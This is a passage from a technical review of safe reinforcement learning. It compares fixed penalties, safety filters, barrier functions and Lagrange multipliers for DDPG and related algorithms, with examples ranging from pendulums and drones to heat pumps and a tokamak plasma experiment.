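The widest margin, 0.23, caused a different conflict in Ball. Targets could appear as close as 0.2 to the boundary, so this margin penalised the ball for reaching some of them. Each task had only one penalty size, so the experiment shows that these particular penalties failed, but not whether a smaller penalty near the wall, or a single large one for touching it, would have worked.

The filter's record of zero violations leaves out the 1,000 random episodes that trained its network, some of which could have ended in violations. Dalal and colleagues have in mind systems in which a cautious backup controller takes over whenever the learning controller crosses a conservative limit, so these violations need not cause damage. The published counts also come from evaluation episodes. The filter protects the controller's training episodes too only if the program adds the exploration noise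 before the filter corrects the action.

### When one step of warning is too little

A filter that looks only one step ahead can react too late, especially when the system has inertia. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the filter's limits inside the real ones, by 0.1 in Ball and 0.05 in Spaceship. The margin a system needs depends on its speed and how hard it can brake.

A filter's limit has to lie inside the viability kernel or on its edge. In the earlier unstable system, x' = 1.1x + u, failure means x passing 20, but once x is above 10, a push of at most 1 cannot prevent failure. A filter with its limit at 20 would still allow the controller to do nothing at x = 15, because x would only rise to 16.5. With its limit at 10, the edge of the kernel, the filter would act in time.

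Control engineers often express such a limit as a *control barrier function*, h(s), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(s') ≥ (1 − η)h(s)

where η is between 0 and 1. The system may use up at most a fraction η of its remaining distance to the boundary in one step. With η = 1, it may go straight to the boundary, and with η = 0, it may not get any closer.

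In the example, let h = 10 − x and η = 0.2. At x = 5, the remaining distance is 5, so it must be at least 4 after the next step. A push of 1 would take x to 6.5, so the filter reduces it to 0.5. At x = 9, the push must be −0.7 or lower. In general, the push u must satisfy u ≤ 2 − 0.3x. At the boundary, x = 10, this requires a push of −1, the strongest available, so every state in the safe set has a permitted action.

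That stops being true if the engineer puts the boundary in the wrong place. With h = 20 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ 4 − 0.3x, and some available push satisfies it up to x = 16.7. Between x = 10 and x = 16.7, the filter would accept every step even though the system was already bound to fail.

### A pendulum and a line of cars

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) added a barrier filter to DDPG and TRPO. The filter starts from a rough model of the system and learns the model's errors during training with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its uncertainty. The filter allows for this uncertainty by requiring extra distance from the boundary. If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the filter picks the action that comes closest to satisfying it.

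In the first test, the controller had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's model used a mass and length of 1.4 instead of the true value of 1, which made torque only 36% as effective in the model as in reality. The pendulum still stayed within the range throughout training with the filter, but went far outside it with plain DDPG. At first, the untrained actor kept driving the pendulum to the edge of the range, where the filter held it. By the end of training, the actor balanced the pendulum upright and the filter no longer intervened.

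This test does not compare a filter with a penalty, because the reward includes no penalty for leaving the safe range. The reward depends on the pendulum's angle, its angular velocity and the torque, so plain DDPG had no extra incentive to stay within 1 radian while it was learning. The task also leaves room for error, because at the edge of the range the motor can accelerate the pendulum about three and a half times as strongly as gravity does.

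Cheng and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system safe with high probability, but the proof may not fully cover this test because it assumes that the model's error depends only on the state. A wrong mass and length also change the effect of the torque. In *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, Huang, Li and Han (2022) later trained DDPG for 150 episodes on nearly the same pendulum. They report that plain DDPG again left the range and that a filter of Cheng's type "sometimes violated" the limit. Their own filter, which allows curved barrier functions instead of straight ones, kept the pendulum inside the range but took longer to compute.

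The second test by Cheng and colleagues did include a penalty. The controller drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel and avoid collisions. Whenever the gap to a neighbouring car was 3 metres or less, the reward fell by 500 divided by the gap, or 250 points per step at 2 metres. The filter separately enforced a gap of at least 2 metres. Plain DDPG had collisions in almost all trials, even late in training. With DDPG, the filter prevented safety violations entirely, but neither version learned a good driving policy, although filtered TRPO did.

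The penalty in this test was also flawed because the controller could reduce it after a collision by driving on. Simulated cars can pass through each other, which makes the gap negative, and the published formula uses the absolute value of 500 divided by the gap. A car that has driven 100 metres past the other therefore loses only 5 points per step. The best policy still avoids collisions, because keeping a gap of more than 3 metres incurs no penalty, but the penalty does little to correct an actor that has already learned to drive through another car.

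A softer way to use a safety estimate is to add it to the actor's objective. Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, trained a second critic on a safety cost and steered DDPG's actor towards actions that should reduce this cost. On a pendulum swing-up task, where they defined a catastrophe as passing through the lowest point, their controller had no catastrophes during training. After about 40,000 steps, it performed as well as plain DDPG did after 500,000. On a simulated two-legged runner, it fell less often than plain DDPG and learned faster. However, the method does not block unsafe actions, and a large enough expected reward can still outweigh the safety term.

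### A penalty and a learned filter on the same vehicle

The most direct comparison of penalties and filters in DDPG control comes from He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. A simulated vehicle had to reach the centre of an area with four round obstacles. They trained one DDPG controller with no safety terms and another with a penalty for breaking the limits, then ran each with and without a filter from 141 starting states. The cost in the table is the squared distance from the centre, summed over 1,000 steps, so lower is better.

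| Controller | Runs within all limits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 100 of 141 | 120 |
| DDPG with a penalty | 116 of 141 | 561 |
| DDPG with a learned filter | 136 of 141 | 188 |
| DDPG with a penalty and a learned filter | 141 of 141 | 612 |

The penalty prevented 16 of the 41 failures but more than quadrupled the cost, because the vehicle sometimes never reached the centre. The filter prevented 36 and raised the cost by 56%. Adding the filter to the penalised controller made every run safe, but it could not correct a policy that had learned to stay away from the centre.

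This filter needs no model of the vehicle while it runs. It uses a function much like DDPG's critic, trained on this target:

max(h(s), lowest value available in the next state)

Here h(s) measures how far the vehicle is outside its limits and is zero or negative within them. The function estimates the worst violation that will follow an action if the controller then acts as safely as it can. The filter allows an action if this value is zero or less. An ordinary critic adds rewards and penalties, so enough reward can offset a violation. This target uses the worst violation instead of a sum, so nothing can offset it and the engineer does not have to choose a penalty size.

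The comparison probably favours the filter somewhat. He and colleagues used only starting states that both their filter and a rival filter classed as safe, and they report results for only one version of the penalty. Their learned filter also has no formal guarantee, and five runs with plain DDPG still broke a limit.

The rival filter used a neural network to predict the vehicle's motion and a barrier function built on those predictions. With plain DDPG, it kept only 112 runs within the limits, fewer than the penalty alone. He and colleagues suggest that errors in the motion model and the barrier function added up. They acknowledge that collecting training data for their own filter inevitably breaks the limits, and propose collecting it in a simulator.

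### Large penalties can work, at a price

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared two penalty sizes with several filters. They used SAC instead of DDPG, and both tasks told the controller to follow a path that leaves the safe region. In one, a simple wheeled vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a curve that swings out to 2.5 metres. In the other, a quadrotor drone had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. The penalty applied at every step outside the limits. For each method, they trained ten controllers and ran each for 1,000 episodes:

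| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Standard barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m |
| Vehicle | Backup filter | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Drone | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Drone | Standard barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
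| Drone | Backup filter | 100% | 0.59 m |

A penalty of 1,000 kept almost every episode safe, and the drone's worst violation was only 4 millimetres, but the error was larger. Even a perfect controller that stayed in the lane would have an error of about 0.35 metres, because the curve itself leaves the lane. The backup filter came much closer to this figure than the large penalty did. The standard barrier filter was also completely safe but followed both paths less accurately than the penalised controllers, so using a filter does not ensure good performance.

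The penalty of 1 was too small for the vehicle task. At the widest point of the curve, a vehicle that stays at the edge of the lane loses about 7.6 points per step for position error, so leaving the lane and losing 1 point scores better. A penalty of 1,000 is about 130 times that 7.6-point loss. A penalty between 10 and 100 might have been safe with a smaller error, but Yun and colleagues did not report results for any penalty in that range.

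With DDPG, which lacks SAC's entropy bonus, the same penalty might leave a smaller safety margin.

At every step, the backup filter simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over from the current state. It allows only actions that would still let the backup controller bring the system to a small region known to be safe, so the whole safe set does not have to be described in advance. Yun and colleagues trained this backup controller first, with a reward for reaching the region quickly and safely. A better backup controller can recover from more states, so the filter can permit more actions. With a simpler, hand-designed backup controller, the vehicle was just as safe, but its error rose from 0.53 to 0.97 metres.

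### What the actor learns behind a filter

A filter changes the data that DDPG learns from. If the actor proposes 0.5 and the filter applies 0.25, the next state results from 0.25. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the critic on the action that the machine carried out. Otherwise, the critic would learn to associate the result of 0.25 with 0.5.

The actor still has to learn to propose safe actions, and the filter can remove the training signal for doing so. In the worked case, the filter changes any proposal above 0.25 to 0.25. Proposals of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore give the same return, so the gradient with respect to the proposal is zero and training does not push the actor to lower it. With several motors, the gradient is zero only in the direction that the filter corrects. The textbook warns that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the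 filter. However, Dalal and colleagues saw fewer corrections as training went on, so an actor can still learn to stay within a filter's limits, perhaps because it generalises from states where the filter is inactive.

Cheng and colleagues trained an extra network to reproduce the filter's earlier corrections and added its output to the actor's, so new learning started from the actions the pendulum had actually received. Another option is to penalize the actor for every correction. A penalty of 4 times the squared correction would subtract 0.25 points in the worked case and push the actor toward smaller actions. It would also add another weight to tune, and too high a penalty could keep the controller away from the limits even when operating near them would improve performance.

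Whether a controller can do without its filter after training seems to depend on where the task reward is highest. The pendulum's filter ended up idle because the reward was highest in the upright position, far from the limit. Yun and colleagues' drone earned more reward the closer it flew to a path above the ceiling. When they removed the filter after training, no episode was safe.

They also tried adding the filter only after training. Every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the drone had trained with the filter. *FAITH* (2026), which trains filters for systems with many state variables, also reports lower returns when the policy has not trained through the filter, because the policy does not adapt to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation so that robots learn tactics that seldom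 trigger it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a suitable filter can still produce the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints, although many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how well a controller can eventually perform. The large errors of the standard barrier filter on the drone suggest that a filter can limit performance if it also blocks many safe actions. That filter corrected only the drone's thrust and could not use its ability to turn.

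### Computing time, scale and guarantees

Filters add little computing time in these examples. The formula from Dalal and colleagues needs only a few multiplications. The learned filter that He and colleagues tested raised the time per action from 0.4 to 2.5 milliseconds, on a vehicle that acted every 50 milliseconds. Model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions at every step, took 17 to 81 milliseconds on the same task. The drone's backup filter needed 0.6 milliseconds per action on a graphics card. Including two walls as well as the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities the filter had to satisfy, but raised the time only to 0.8 milliseconds. Training the drone's controller through the filter took almost 13 hours.

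Finding the safe set is harder. A grid with 100 points for each state variable has 100 million points for a vehicle with four variables and 10²⁰ for a drone with ten. Simulating a backup controller avoids the grid, but the guarantee by Yun and colleagues requires an accurate, deterministic model or simulator. They have not yet tested the method on hardware, with uncertain dynamics or with limits that the controller must detect through its sensors.

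Learning the filter from data relaxes these requirements but can bring back the problem of choosing a penalty. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter using PPO and a separate reward. The reward subtracts a fixed amount for breaking a limit and a further amount if the violation is serious enough to end the episode. It also includes a penalty for changing the proposed action and a bonus for leaving it almost unchanged. If the violation penalty is too small compared with the penalty for changing actions, the filter may learn to let unsafe actions through. *FAITH* also depends on a penalty weight. Cutting the maximum weight to a quarter of its original value made the controller less safe and its worst violations larger.

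## Can the algorithm set the penalty itself?

An algorithm can adjust the weight of a penalty during training if the engineer sets a limit on some measured safety cost. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The limit is often in physical units, such as hours outside a temperature range, and the engineer chooses it instead of a number of penalty points. This works best when the limit is above zero. With a limit of zero, the weight can only rise, and the engineer has to choose its maximum.

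### A limit instead of a weight

A *constrained problem* keeps safety out of the reward. The task and effort terms stay in the reward, and a separate signal, the cost, measures safety. On the cart-pole, the cost could be 1 for every step that the cart spends more than 3 metres from the centre and 0 for every other step. If R is the expected return, C the expected total cost and d the limit, the problem is

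maximise R, subject to C ≤ d

The usual method combines the two in one objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ:

R − λ(C − d)

The actor maximises this objective for the current λ. Since λd does not depend on the actor, this is the same as training with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

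Here η is the multiplier's learning rate. In their experiments with CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation), Belouadah and colleagues used a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. With those settings, three updates on the cart-pole might go like this:

| Update | Measured cost | Distance from limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 1.226 |
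| 2 | 40 | +15 | 1.751 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.401 |

At the second update, the cost was already falling but was still above the limit, so the multiplier kept rising. The multiplier peaked as the cost crossed the limit, so the actor kept reducing the cost well below it. Suppose that a multiplier of 0.5 would hold the cost at the limit of 25. If the cost stays at 15, the multiplier needs three more updates to fall to 0.5, and until then the controller gives up reward for more safety than the limit requires. The multiplier then keeps falling until the cost is back at 25. By then it is too low, and the cost rises above the limit again.

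These swings can last a long time. Belouadah and colleagues trained for 10 million steps and updated the multiplier every 20,000 steps, so three updates take 60,000 steps. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but prolongs the early violations. At a tenth of the original rate, the first update would raise the multiplier to only 0.12.

### A second critic for cost

To use a multiplier with DDPG, the program stores the cost of each step next to the reward and trains a second critic, Qᶜ, to predict future cost. Its target has the same form as the reward critic's:

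yᶜ = c + γQᶜ'(s', μ'(s'))

The actor then follows the difference between the two slopes:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ [∇ₐQ(s, a) − λ∇ₐQᶜ(s, a)] · ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s)

Suppose one more newton of force would raise the expected return by 0.4 and the expected cost by 0.3. The combined slope is then 0.4 − 0.3λ, so the actor increases the force when λ = 1 (slope 0.1) and reduces it when λ = 2 (slope −0.2).

A single critic trained on the reward minus λ times the cost would have to relearn its estimates whenever λ changed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) identifies this weakness in its own single-critic baseline. With separate critics for reward and cost, a new λ immediately changes the direction of the actor's update.

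The limit must be on the same scale as the cost estimate. A cost of 25 spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, for which a critic with γ = 0.99 estimates a discounted total of about 2.5. Comparing that estimate with a limit of 25 would allow ten times the intended cost.

The cost critic can underestimate because the actor seeks low costs, just as the reward critic overestimates because the actor seeks high values. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when SAC was trained with a multiplier, the cost critic's estimates fell to about −800, although the true cost could only be between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed. Preventing the estimates from going below zero fixed the problem.

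### DDPG with a multiplier on ten tasks

OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for an open-source library, compares plain DDPG with two versions that adjust a multiplier. The walking and running tasks count a cost for exceeding a speed limit, and the navigation tasks count one for entering hazardous areas. The limit is 25 throughout. These are the mean rewards and costs on four of the ten tasks:

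| Task | DDPG: reward, cost | With a multiplier: reward, cost | With a PID multiplier: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 861, 235 | 1,271, 33 | 2,078, 18 |
| Two-legged runner | 11,377, 981 | 2,743, 0.3 | 2,738, 36 |
| Car driving to goals | 37.0, 57 | 22.8, 17 | 19.4, 18 |
| Point robot moving to goals | 25.6, 42 | 17.2, 20 | 19.9, 23 |

Plain DDPG exceeded the cost limit on all ten tasks. With the ordinary multiplier, its mean cost was within the limit on seven. The runner lost three quarters of its reward, probably because of the speed limit rather than a failure to learn, since TD3 and SAC with multipliers scored almost the same. On the four-legged robot, the constrained versions got more reward than plain DDPG, which had barely learned the task.

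Costs varied widely around their means. With the ordinary multiplier, the point robot's cost averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 32, so some evaluations must have gone far over the limit. The benchmark also has no version of DDPG with a fixed penalty, so although it shows that multipliers reduce cost, it can't show whether they do so better than a fixed penalty.

### Damping the swings

The ordinary update adds up all past violations, a method control engineers call integral control. A PID multiplier adds a proportional term, which depends only on the current violation, and a derivative term, which depends on its trend. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a PID multiplier with SAC to reduce overshoot. Adding a proportional term of 0.02 times the violation to the cart-pole example gives weights of 1.93, 2.05 and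 1.20. The weight falls by 0.85 instead of 0.35 when the cost drops below the limit.

In OmniSafe's tests, using a PID controller to update the multiplier made no consistent difference for DDPG. The PID version met the limit on six tasks, and the ordinary multiplier met it on seven. The PID version has three gains to tune instead of one learning rate, and OmniSafe used the same settings for every task.

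CSPO adds a correction that acts only while the cost is above the limit. The correction also depends on how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy:

effective weight = λ + α(C − d) / g²

Here g is the length of the cost's gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the cost is 10 above the limit and α is 0.3, the correction adds 0.75 to the penalty weight if g is 2, but only 0.12 if g is 5. The smaller correction reduces the risk of overshooting. The correction disappears once the cost is within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem.

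CSPO, which builds on PPO, was tested against 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five training runs each. Its average cost stayed within the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. PPO with an ordinary multiplier met the limit on five tasks and exceeded it on the other four, mostly by a small amount. On the one-legged hopper, CSPO scored 1,692 and the ordinary multiplier scored 607, both within the limit. The gap was smaller on the point robot's goal task, where CSPO scored 23.8 and the ordinary multiplier 21.8. On the two-legged runner, CSPO scored 2,008, but four other methods scored higher while staying within the limit, the best of them reaching 2,871.

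Two of the rival methods use penalties that depend on the cost limit. IPO's penalty rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit, but its average cost exceeded 25 on eight of the nine tasks. EPO, which trains a separate network to set the penalty, stayed within the limit on eight tasks but earned less reward than CSPO on every task except the runner. None of the methods simply subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, as many DDPG users do, so these results provide little evidence about that kind of penalty.

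### A limit of zero on a heat pump

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of fixed weights and multipliers in DDPG in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. Every 15 minutes, their controller sets the power of a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. The reward is the negative of the energy used, and the cost is how many degrees the room is outside a comfort range that narrows when the family is at home.

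They trained DDPG with thirteen fixed weights (twelve between 0.02 and 2, and one of 100) and with a multiplier that had a limit of zero and a maximum of 100. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
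| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG with a multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Model predictive control, near-strict limits | 2.30 | 4.3 |

The multiplier reached 100 in every run. A simulated period can begin with the room already outside the comfort range, and the house has no cooling, so no controller can bring the total violation to zero. With a limit of zero, C − d is always positive and the update never lowers the multiplier. The algorithm therefore raised the weight to the maximum the team had chosen instead of finding a suitable value, and a different maximum would have given a different controller.

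At nearly the same energy use, the fixed weight of 100 left less than half as much discomfort as the multiplier. This may be partly because Liebeskind and colleagues used different criteria to choose the training settings for each method. For the fixed weight, they chose the settings that gave the best weighted sum of energy and discomfort. For the multiplier, they chose those that used the least energy while leaving no more discomfort than the conventional controller, a much looser standard.

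The results with fixed weights also show that a penalty may not need to be set precisely. At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all, which left 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Energy use depended strongly on the weight only between about 0.05 and 0.4. When the weight increased more than fivefold, from 0.375 to 2, the energy used by DDPG and SAC rose by less than 10%, while discomfort fell by a factor of about seven.

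A limit above zero would let the multiplier settle. The engineer could allow, for example, 10 kelvin-hours of violation per fortnight, a figure a building manager can understand and dispute. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that this is a different requirement, because it limits the total violation instead of requiring comfort at every moment.

### When the limit allows some risk

Massiani and colleagues proved that, for deterministic systems, a large enough penalty gives the best safe controller when the allowed risk is zero. They also constructed a small example in which some risk is allowed and no penalty gives the best controller within the limit.

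The system starts in a safe state and has two possible actions. One stays there and earns nothing. The other earns 1 point and leads to failure at the next step, which incurs a penalty p. The discount factor is 0.1, so the penalty counts as 0.1p when the controller makes its choice. If the controller takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected score is

θ(1 − 0.1p)

Massiani and colleagues measure risk as the discounted probability of failure and allow at most 0.01. Here that risk is 0.1θ, where θ is the probability of taking the risky action, so the best permitted policy takes that action 10% of the time.

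With a penalty of 9, the score is 0.1θ, so the best policy always takes the risky action. With a penalty of 11, the score is −0.1θ, so the best policy never takes it. At exactly 10, the score is zero for every θ, so maximising it cannot distinguish the desired 10% policy from one that always fails or one that never fails.

DDPG's deterministic actor cannot represent the 10% policy in this example. It can only take the risk every time, which breaks the limit, or never, which earns nothing. A multiplier would make it alternate between the two. The multiplier rises by 0.09η after a risky round and falls by 0.01η after a safe one, so it stays near 10 only if one round in ten is risky. The average over training meets the limit exactly, but no single controller follows the 10% policy, and the one the engineer keeps depends on when training stops.

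Many control problems avoid this difficulty because they allow intermediate actions. If a vehicle's reward is its speed v and its expected cost is v², the best speed for a multiplier λ is 1/(2λ). With a cost limit of 0.25, the multiplier settles at 1 and the vehicle drives at a speed of 0.5. Small errors in the multiplier change the speed only slightly. The problem returns when the choice is between separate options, such as a short route past a hazard and a long route around it. Even then, if the limit applies to the average over many starting positions, a deterministic actor can take the short route from some positions and the long one from others.

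A limit on expected cost also does not cap the cost of a single run. If 99 runs have zero cost and one has a cost of 2,500, the average is 25 and the controller meets a limit of 25. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* objects to such limits because they can permit rare catastrophic failures.

### Estimating a penalty from the critic

*ROSARL* keeps the penalty in the reward but has the algorithm estimate its size. It considers tasks with random dynamics, in which an episode ends at either a goal or an unsafe state. Because chance can make some failures unavoidable, a policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of failure. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are.

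In the simplest example, the agent loses one point per step, the goal is two steps away, and the unsafe state is one step away. Entering the unsafe state is the better choice if the penalty is 1, but any penalty above 2 makes it better to reach the goal.

Randomness raises the requirement because a safer policy may reduce the probability of failure only slightly. *ROSARL* calls the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to this probability the controllability, K. It calls the longest expected time to the end of an episode the diameter, D. A safer policy might lose the full range of rewards, r_max − r_min, on each of D steps and gain only K times the penalty P in return. This suggests the formula

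P = (r_max − r_min) × D / K

For rewards between −0.1 and 1 and a diameter of 50 steps, the penalty is 55 if K = 1 and 275 if K = 0.2. The 2023 paper presented this formula as exact, but a 2024 poster on *ROSARL* gives only upper and lower bounds based on D and K. The poster also states that finding the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

The practical algorithm records the lowest and highest state values that the critic has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty, without calculating D or K. If the estimates have ranged from −3 to 12, each unsafe step gets a reward of −15. This assumes K = 1, but accidental failures lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty over time.

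With DDPG, that feedback could make the penalty too large. If the critic learns that failure is certain from some state, its estimate there can fall to −15. The recorded range is then −15 to 12, and the penalty rises to 27. The recorded range never shrinks, so one large overestimate early in training would raise the penalty permanently.

*ROSARL* first tests the method with Q-learning on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal earns 1 point, each step loses 0.1, and a quarter of the agent's moves are random. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty did reasonably well on both safety and learning speed. When more of the moves were random, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer paths, although it still failed more often because it started next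 to the lava.

A harder test used a simulated robot that moves to goals among obstacles. Any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Over ten training runs, TRPO with the estimated penalty failed far less often than plain TRPO, TRPO with a multiplier, or CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which tries to stay within the cost limit at every update. It also earned less reward, partly because it took wide detours. CPO and TRPO with a multiplier had a cost limit of zero, which was the best limit the team tried but is also the condition in which a multiplier is least useful.

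*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method that bases the penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates, with no new settings to tune. The method works with any algorithm that estimates state values. In *ROSARL*'s version, however, it works only for unsafe states that end the episode, so it would not suit the heat pump's comfort range.

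### The case for each approach

A constraint is easier to maintain than a fixed penalty when the rest of the reward changes. If an engineer doubles the task reward, a fixed penalty must also double to keep the same balance, while a multiplier adjusts itself to the same limit. A customer or regulator can also check the limit. These advantages helped make multipliers a standard tool. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes them as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. Belouadah and colleagues trace part of their popularity to a 2019 benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in which simple multiplier methods matched or beat more elaborate ones such as CPO.

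Whichever approach the engineer chooses, DDPG has fewer chances to fail during training than PPO or TRPO, because it reuses stored data and so needs fewer new steps. *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy*, a benchmark of six algorithms on 30 tasks, found that, at the same level of performance, methods that learn from stored data had better safety results than methods that need fresh data.

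Penalties need only one critic and one objective, and their weight does not lag behind the controller's behaviour. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO and found controllers that met the constraints.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, argue that cost critics learn poorly when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Such a critic needs many examples of collisions before it can predict them, and it learns nothing about how close other states are to danger. They propose a graded penalty instead. When a robot collides, the program marks a small region around that state and records the action that caused the collision. Whenever the robot returns to such a region, the program samples nearby states and subtracts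 from the reward a penalty equal to the share of them in which the current policy would repeat the action. If the policy would repeat it in 30 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.3.

On robot navigation and standard simulated tasks, this penalty gave higher performance and fewer visits to unsafe states than both ordinary cost penalties and a constrained method. The navigation robots chose from a short list of speeds and turns, but DDPG actions are continuous, so the engineer would also have to decide how similar two forces must be to count as the same mistake.

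## What did different penalty thresholds do in a fusion experiment?

The level of risk at which a penalty begins can matter as much as the penalty's weight. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used DDPG to train three controllers, each with a different threshold, and tested each once on DIII-D, a research reactor in San Diego. The most cautious controller lost the plasma, while the other two sustained it until the planned end.

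### Tearing instability

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot hydrogen plasma in a magnetic field. The field lines wind around the ring on nested surfaces. The safety factor q is the number of times a line goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. Where q = 2, each line closes on itself after two long turns and one short one. The plasma's electrical resistance can let the field break there and reconnect into separate loops, called magnetic islands. This tearing instability lets energy escape and can end in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. In ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction, even a few disruptions could do irreversible damage.

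Higher pressure gives more fusion power but usually makes tearing more likely. Seo and colleagues worked in conditions like those planned for ITER, with q near 3 at the plasma's edge and little twisting force from the heating beams. The q = 2 surface then lies close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly, so islands easily lock to the wall and cause a disruption.

The experiment measured plasma pressure as βN, which scales it to the magnetic field and the plasma current. In one discharge, or run of the machine, a conventional controller held βN at 2.3. A large tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. In another discharge, the plasma stayed stable at a βN of 1.7. The learned controller had to reach a higher pressure than in the second discharge without the instability seen in the first.

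### Where the penalty comes from

The actor reads five profiles of the plasma, such as its temperature and rotation, at 33 points each. It sets the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma's cross-section. A separate neural network predicts βN and a tearing risk T, between 0 and 1, for 25 milliseconds after the action. The reward depends on a threshold k:

R = βN if T < k

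R = k − T otherwise

There is no effort term. The expression k − T looks like the penalty, but most of the penalty is the pressure reward that the controller forfeits. With k = 0.5 and a βN of 2.3, a rise in T from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the reward from 2.3 to −0.01. Of the 2.31 points lost, 2.3 are forfeited pressure. The same holds at the highest possible risk:

| Threshold k | Reward just below k | Reward at T = 1 | Share of the loss that is forfeited pressure |
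|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 88% |

The penalty k − T would be too weak if the controller still earned βN above the threshold. Suppose the reward there were βN + k − T, and extra beam power raised βN from 2.0 to 2.3 and T from just under 0.5 to 0.7. Crossing the threshold would then raise the reward from 2.0 to 2.1. Under the actual reward, which drops βN above the threshold, the same change lowers it from 2.0 to −0.2. The k − T term is still useful because, unlike a flat penalty, it gives the actor a gradient towards lower risk.

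Below the threshold k, the reward does not depend on risk, so at equal pressure a T of 0.05 gives the same reward as a T of 0.49. Where pressure and risk rise together, the best policy increases the pressure until T almost reaches k, so the choice of k sets the safety margin.

### The three discharges

The controller with k = 0.2 kept the predicted risk below 0.2 for the first five seconds. A large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The risk model could forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power further. However, the power was already at the minimum the operators had set to stop the plasma from falling back into a state that holds heat poorly. The training had not included this minimum.

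With k = 0.5, the controller sustained the plasma to the end of the planned high-current phase. The estimated risk stayed just below 0.5, and the pressure recovered towards the end. The plasma achieved more pressure over time than the stable reference discharge at 1.7. With k = 0.7, the controller raised the pressure more aggressively during the first 3.5 seconds. The estimated risk then rose to about 0.7 and stayed there, but the plasma did not disrupt.

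Seo and colleagues conclude that a threshold can be too low as well as too high. The first discharge is weak evidence that a threshold can be too low, because training left out the machine's minimum power, which could also explain the result. A controller with a low threshold commands low power more often, so it reaches the minimum more often. Suppose the actor's output is 2 megawatts, which would give a T of 0.18, but the machine applies its minimum of 3 megawatts and T becomes 0.25. During training, the actor receives the full pressure reward for this output. On the machine, T is over the threshold, and lowering the output further changes nothing. If training had applied the same minimum, the actor could have learned to change the plasma's shape instead. Retraining the controller with the minimum included would show whether a threshold of 0.2 is itself a problem.

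Less power is not always safer, either. Seo and colleagues found plasma conditions in which raising the beam power lowers the predicted risk.

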